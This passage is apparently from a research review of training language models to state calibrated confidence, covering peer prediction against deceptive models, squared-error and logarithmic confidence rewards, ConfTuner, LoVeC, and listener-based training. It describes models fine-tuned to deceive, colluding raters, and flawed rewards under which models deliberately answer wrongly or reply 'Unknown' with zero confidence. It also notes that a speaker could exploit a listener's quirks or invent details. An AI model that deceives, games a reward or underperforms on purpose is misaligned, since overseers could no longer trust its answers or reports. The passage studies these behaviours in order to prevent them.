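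The tests also involve only a mild form of collusion, because each deceiver followed its own instructions without coordinating with the others. Deceivers that agreed on the same wrong answer would probably be harder to defeat. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second rater at random after all the reports are in, which makes it harder for two raters to collude. This would do little if every rater in the pool followed the same rule. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues proposed mixing many different models with human participants, but described large, diverse pools as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

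### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the reward could make a deceptive model truthful again. They assembled 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including maths, law and medicine, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer had a high peer prediction score and the rejected answer had a low one.

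The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of their size. Accuracy before this training was 50.8%. The table shows results for three versions of the deceptive model.

| Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after peer prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
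| 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The researchers also used a model as an ordinary judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. Training on these ratings recovered less accuracy, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or the much larger Mistral-7B. The SmolLM-135M result is especially useful because the same weak model did better as an expert than as a judge.

Three of the four participants in the experiment had no instructions to deceive, so the training pairs could draw on plenty of honest answers. A developer whose models were all deceptive wouldn't have that advantage. The same training improved the truthfulness of models that had been made deceptive, but it had little effect on other models.

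Qiu and colleagues describe the method as robust to optimisation, but the speaker learned from a fixed set of answers. With reinforcement learning, it might find nonsense that sways a 135-million-parameter expert, as the ShapeWorld speaker did with its listener.

### Why weaker experts sometimes do better

In separate tests, the researchers prompted copies of the same model to be honest or deceptive, then measured how well the scores identified the honest ones. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Peer prediction worked better as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, including when the participants were more than 100 times its size. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

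Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears an informant. A source makes little difference to a capable expert, which can already predict the target's answer well. Suppose the expert initially gives that answer a 95% chance, and an honest source raises this to 97% while a deceptive one lowers it to 90%. The two sources' scores differ by only 0.07. If a weaker expert starts at 50%, and the honest source raises this to 80% while the deceptive one lowers it to 20%, the difference is 1.39. An ordinary judge has nothing to compare the source's answer with, so a persuasive lie can earn a high rating.

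But the trend isn't smooth. Another test used an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B as participants. This table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, where guessing would give 50%.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% |
| SmolLM-360M | 79% |

The two smallest experts did best, but the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance. The two 7-billion-parameter experts also performed differently, so size isn't the only factor. The researchers recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so choosing an expert still requires some labels.

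Identifying honest models is also different from identifying correct answers. Qiu and colleagues measured how scores correlated with correctness for four participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the differences between columns matter more than the size of the numbers. The 7-billion-parameter judge did best, while peer prediction with an expert of that size tended to favour wrong answers. A developer with a judge about as capable as the speaker would do better to use the judge than peer prediction.

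Another possible explanation for small experts' success is that they simply expect Bob's answer to resemble Alice's. Honest answers might then score well because they are more alike than lies are. Qiu and colleagues tested this by using participants from different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Weaker experts still did better, so similarity to an honest majority can't be the whole explanation. But similarity could matter even with equal numbers, since a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones.

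The style of a source's answers might also raise its score. The expert predicts responses of 300 to 1,000 words, and the final answer is only a small part of each. Suppose a response has 700 tokens, and a source with a similar style raises the log probability of each token by 0.01. That adds 7 to the source's score, while raising the probability of the final answer from 25% to 100% adds only 1.39.

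Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to write false but convincing answers, which may have a recognisable style, so Qiu and colleagues also tested the speaker that Wen and colleagues trained on simulated approval. Weaker experts again did better. This speaker's deception is more realistic, but it comes from the reading experiment that Chandna and colleagues disputed.

### Errors that other models share

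Peer prediction compares answers with each other, so it can reward a mistake that most participants make. Suppose the expert initially assigns a 75% chance that the target will give the obvious answer, 3, to puzzles like the one about the rolling circle. The expert raises this to 80% if the source says 3, and lowers it to 60% if the source says 4, because the target is more likely to avoid the mistake when the source does.

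A source that knows only that the answer is 4 also expects the target to say 3 with 60% probability. It earns 0.05 on average by saying 4 and −0.05 by saying 3, so it does better to answer honestly. But a source may also recognise the puzzle as a well-known trick question and be 90% sure that the target will say 3. That source earns −0.15 on average by saying 4 and 0.04 by saying 3, so it does better to give the answer it knows is wrong.

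The first theorem excludes this case by assuming that a participant's only private information is its own answer. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem among employees who know both what they think of a plan and what the boss will think of it. They cite a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which no scoring rule can fully separate the two opinions, so the employee becomes at least partly a yes-man. Asking the employee for both sometimes helps. A language model could likewise give its own answer and predict the common one, but Qiu and colleagues' final method scores a single answer.

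A source also has no incentive to reveal something that only it knows. If the fact has no bearing on what the target will say, disclosing it can't improve the expert's forecast. This is a serious limitation for supervising a model that knows more than any of its peers, since its most valuable answers may be those no other model could give.

The results by subject suggest that peer prediction is least reliable for factual recall. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, though they haven't tested this. LACIE and Band and colleagues' speaker were both trained on trivia questions, which also test general knowledge, so peer prediction would be a poor replacement for the correct answers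 in those games.

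## Scoring stated confidence without a listener

Peer prediction is meant for questions whose correct answers nobody knows. When developers know the answers, they can train the model without a listener. The model states a percentage confidence with its answer, and a proper scoring rule compares that percentage with whether the answer was right. This is the main alternative to LACIE and to Band and colleagues' method, which need both the correct answers and a listener.

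### One point for a right answer, minus the squared error

Damani and colleagues add a confidence score to the usual reward for correctness. If q is the stated confidence, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

outcome − (q − outcome)²

When a speaker states confidence q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and loses q² for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the speaker states 60%, it earns 0.84 when the answer is right and loses 0.36 when the answer is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 or loses 0.81, and the average falls to 0.27.

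If the speaker has probability p of being right and states confidence q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The speaker does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average, so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. A speaker that is right 80% of the time and says so averages 0.64, compared with 0.36 at 60%. A deliberate error stated with 0% confidence earns 0, so it never beats an honest attempt.

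The reward for improving is small on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a reward for correctness alone, each improvement would add 0.10. Training may therefore favor improvement on questions the model already usually gets right.

To test the reward, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs to answer from. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence as a percentage. The table compares it with a model trained for correctness alone, both on its own and paired with a second 7-billion-parameter model that estimates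 whether each answer is right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

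The model became almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA and lost less than one point of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, its stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. When it gave several conflicting answers to the same question from those datasets, its confidences also tended to add up to more than 100%.

A separate run on maths lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. But the second model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

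Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding an analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewards that make a model give up

Small changes to this reward can ruin it. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with up to 13 rewards, including the one above. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 3B on a similar version of HotpotQA. If the model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, a deliberately wrong answer stated with almost no confidence earns more than an honest attempt.

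| Reward | Deliberate error pays below | Accuracy with both essential paragraphs | Accuracy with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

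Doubling the weight on the squared error reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth when it had both paragraphs it needed, and by more than half when it had neither. A speaker that gives up on questions it will probably get wrong would show this pattern. By the end of training, some models were answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The theory shows when a model would earn more reward by giving up, but not whether it will learn to do so in training. With the doubled weight, accuracy hardly changed on one maths dataset and fell to almost zero on a harder one. Damani and colleagues had tried rewards with the same flaw and found no clear evidence of the behaviour, so a trial run where the behaviour doesn't appear isn't proof that a reward is safe.

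Giving a logarithmic score less weight can stop it from reducing accuracy. Tan and colleagues multiplied the score by about 0.19 and kept confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%, and accuracy returned to the level of correctness-only training.

They also compared safe rewards that treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The squared error penalises a speaker equally for stating a confidence 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less confident models. The most extreme of them lowered accuracy on the easier questions in the harder maths dataset to 33%, compared with 53% when the reward was for correctness alone, even though answering wrongly on purpose never increased the reward.

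### Training only the number

ConfTuner avoids the problem by scoring the confidence after the model has already written its answer. Li and colleagues take the probability that the model assigns to each number from 0 to 100 as the next token, and calculate:

loss = sum over every number i of P(i) × (outcome − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong, and the model was 70% likely to write "90" and 30% likely to write "20", the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. Training then moves probability towards the lower numbers. The researchers prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right. The method may need so little data because each answer provides information about all 101 numbers, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the number the model wrote.

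Training took four minutes on four GPUs, compared with 26 minutes for LACIE. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04, while accuracy dropped from 36% to 33%. ECE for Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42.

A model can learn something from a scoring rule without training. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues had models answer 50 questions and showed them a score after each one. A right answer at 99% confidence earned 60 points, and a wrong one lost 187. They then put the record of this game into the prompt for new questions and told the model to think step by step. Average ECE across four models fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Step-by-step reasoning without the game lowered it to 0.17, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning.

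### A number for every sentence

Direct scoring can also handle long text. *LoVeC* trains a model to put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and gives it a factuality score f between 0 and 1. If c is the stated confidence on the same scale, the reward for the sentence depends on:

f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

This is highest when c equals f. The researchers average it over the sentences and add other terms, including one for informativeness. Without such terms, a model could score well by writing only sentences that are obviously true or obviously false. The researchers report that training did not reduce the length or overall factuality of the responses.

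The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained on descriptions of people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about. The table gives a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that allows for partly correct sentences. The comparison method, LUQ, estimates confidence by sampling several responses and checking whether they agree.

| Method | Training topics | Biographies | Other Wikipedia topics |
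|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ, no training | 0.215 | 0.295 | 0.232 |
| Fine-tuning on correctly scored examples | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.278 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.082 | 0.111 | 0.051 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.040 |

The DPO pairs contained the same sentences with right and wrong scores, so they trained the model only to score. In a test with another model, Gemma-2-9B, the method was also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it needs only one response. These results weaken the argument that long text requires a listener.

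### Whether the prose changes too

An accurate confidence number doesn't help much if the wording beside it influences the reader more. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers, while hedging lowered it. A model that writes "It was definitely Alfred Deakin. Confidence: 20%" would get a good confidence score for a wrong answer, regardless of how "definitely" affects the reader.

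*LoVeC* deliberately keeps confidence scores separate from the prose, so that software can read them without any change to the text. In one example, the trained models' most likely score for a false sentence about the AI model MiniGPT4 was 2 out of 10. The sentence calls MiniGPT4 "lightweight and efficient" without expressing any doubt, so anyone who copied it without the score would pass on the error with no sign that it was uncertain.

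Training a model to state its confidence as a number changes which errors come with high stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors became low-confidence errors, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. But the training applied only after the model had finished reasoning, so the result is evidence only about the stated number, not the tone of the reasoning.

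In the most relevant test, Li and colleagues asked a Llama model trained with ConfTuner to express its uncertainty in words. It produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". Li and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge how confident each response sounded.

| Model and form of confidence | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number | 0.28 | 0.59 |
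| Untrained, words | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| ConfTuner, number | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| ConfTuner, words | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Training also improved calibration when the model stated its confidence in words, but it lowered ECE by less than switching the untrained model from numbers to words had. On one of the five datasets, training made the worded confidence worse, raising ECE from 0.11 to 0.17. Because the prompt asked for uncertainty, which most users don't do, the experiment can't show whether the model would stop sounding sure in an ordinary reply. GPT-4o may also have interpreted the hedges differently than people would.

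Training a model on numerical confidence may not correct its tone. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to rate how assertive models' explanations sounded, and found that they often sounded assertive when the models' internal certainty was low. Rating explanations the same way before and after training on numerical confidence would show whether the gap between tone and internal certainty closes.

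Another option is to calibrate the number first and then convert it into words. The method from Yeh and colleagues described earlier does this with a list of hedges, for which three small language models supplied up to 180 ratings each. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead fine-tunes a model to hedge. On one set of factual questions, the model's hedges predicted correctness better than stated numbers did. The paper measures confidence by averaging readers' ratings, but acknowledges that an average is a poor fit because people interpret hedges so differently. Both methods depend on how readers interpret words, but they collect the interpretations in advance, so the speaker isn't rewarded for influencing a listener.

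### What a listener adds and what it costs

The best reason to use a listener is that it can react to tone and invented details, which don't affect a squared-error reward. But as with LACIE, training with one discourages invented details only when they support wrong answers.

A listener can also help when a question depends on several claims. Suppose a biography says that a chemist was born in Lyon and went to school there, with 80% confidence in each claim. The chance that both are right is 80% if the claims are true or false together, but 64% if they are independent. Scoring each claim separately doesn't distinguish these cases, but a speaker rewarded for how well a listener forecasts whether both claims are right would gain by explaining how they are connected.

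Finally, training with a listener can adapt the text to readers who discount or exaggerate what they are told, but this helps only if the listener resembles the eventual readers. A speaker trained to state a number has a simpler task, because the scoring rule always treats 60% the same way. Software can use the number too. Li and colleagues sent a model's least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision, and accuracy was up to 9.3% higher when they chose those answers by ConfTuner's scores rather than the untrained model's.

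A listener has to read every training response, and Band and colleagues needed a surrogate reader larger than the speaker. The speaker can also learn the listener's quirks, and it gains reward from anything that moves the listener in the right direction, including bad arguments. Scoring the squared difference between the stated confidence and a label avoids this problem because there is no listener to persuade, but the score still depends on accurate labels. In the reinforcement learning version of *LoVeC*, a copy of the model being trained checks the facts, so a false sentence that the checker accepts can earn a high reward when stated with high confidence.

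Direct scoring looks like the better default for short answers with known labels, in products that show the confidence number. The case for a listener is strongest for ordinary prose, but there is also the least evidence about either method there.

### The comparison that is missing

The only direct comparison of the two approaches is Li and colleagues' test of ConfTuner against LACIE, which scored stated percentages and labels instead of free text. For long text, *LoVeC* left Band and colleagues' method out of its comparison because confidence expressed in ordinary language is hard to score automatically. No published experiment appears to compare the two approaches on what people believe after reading ordinary text.

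Such an experiment would train four versions of one model with the same questions, labels and computing budget. The first would learn from the squared-error reward on its stated number. The second would add a step that turns the number into words. The third would earn the same correctness reward, but with the squared error calculated from a listener's forecast instead of the stated number. The fourth, trained for correctness alone, would be the baseline for measuring how much either kind of confidence training adds.

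The test prompts should be ordinary questions that don't mention confidence. People who don't know the answers would read the replies and estimate how likely each one is to be right, and the researchers would compare the accuracy of these estimates. The researchers would also need to count refusals separately and check for invented supporting details, since a speaker can make readers' estimates more accurate by refusing to answer or by inventing details.

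The experiment would have to be much larger than LACIE's human test, which had about 40 wrong answers from each model. If people accepted 40% of wrong answers from one model and 30% from another, researchers would need about 350 independent judgments of wrong answers per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the version that turns numbers into words did as well as the one trained with a listener, developers would have little reason to take on the extra expense and risk of training with a listener.
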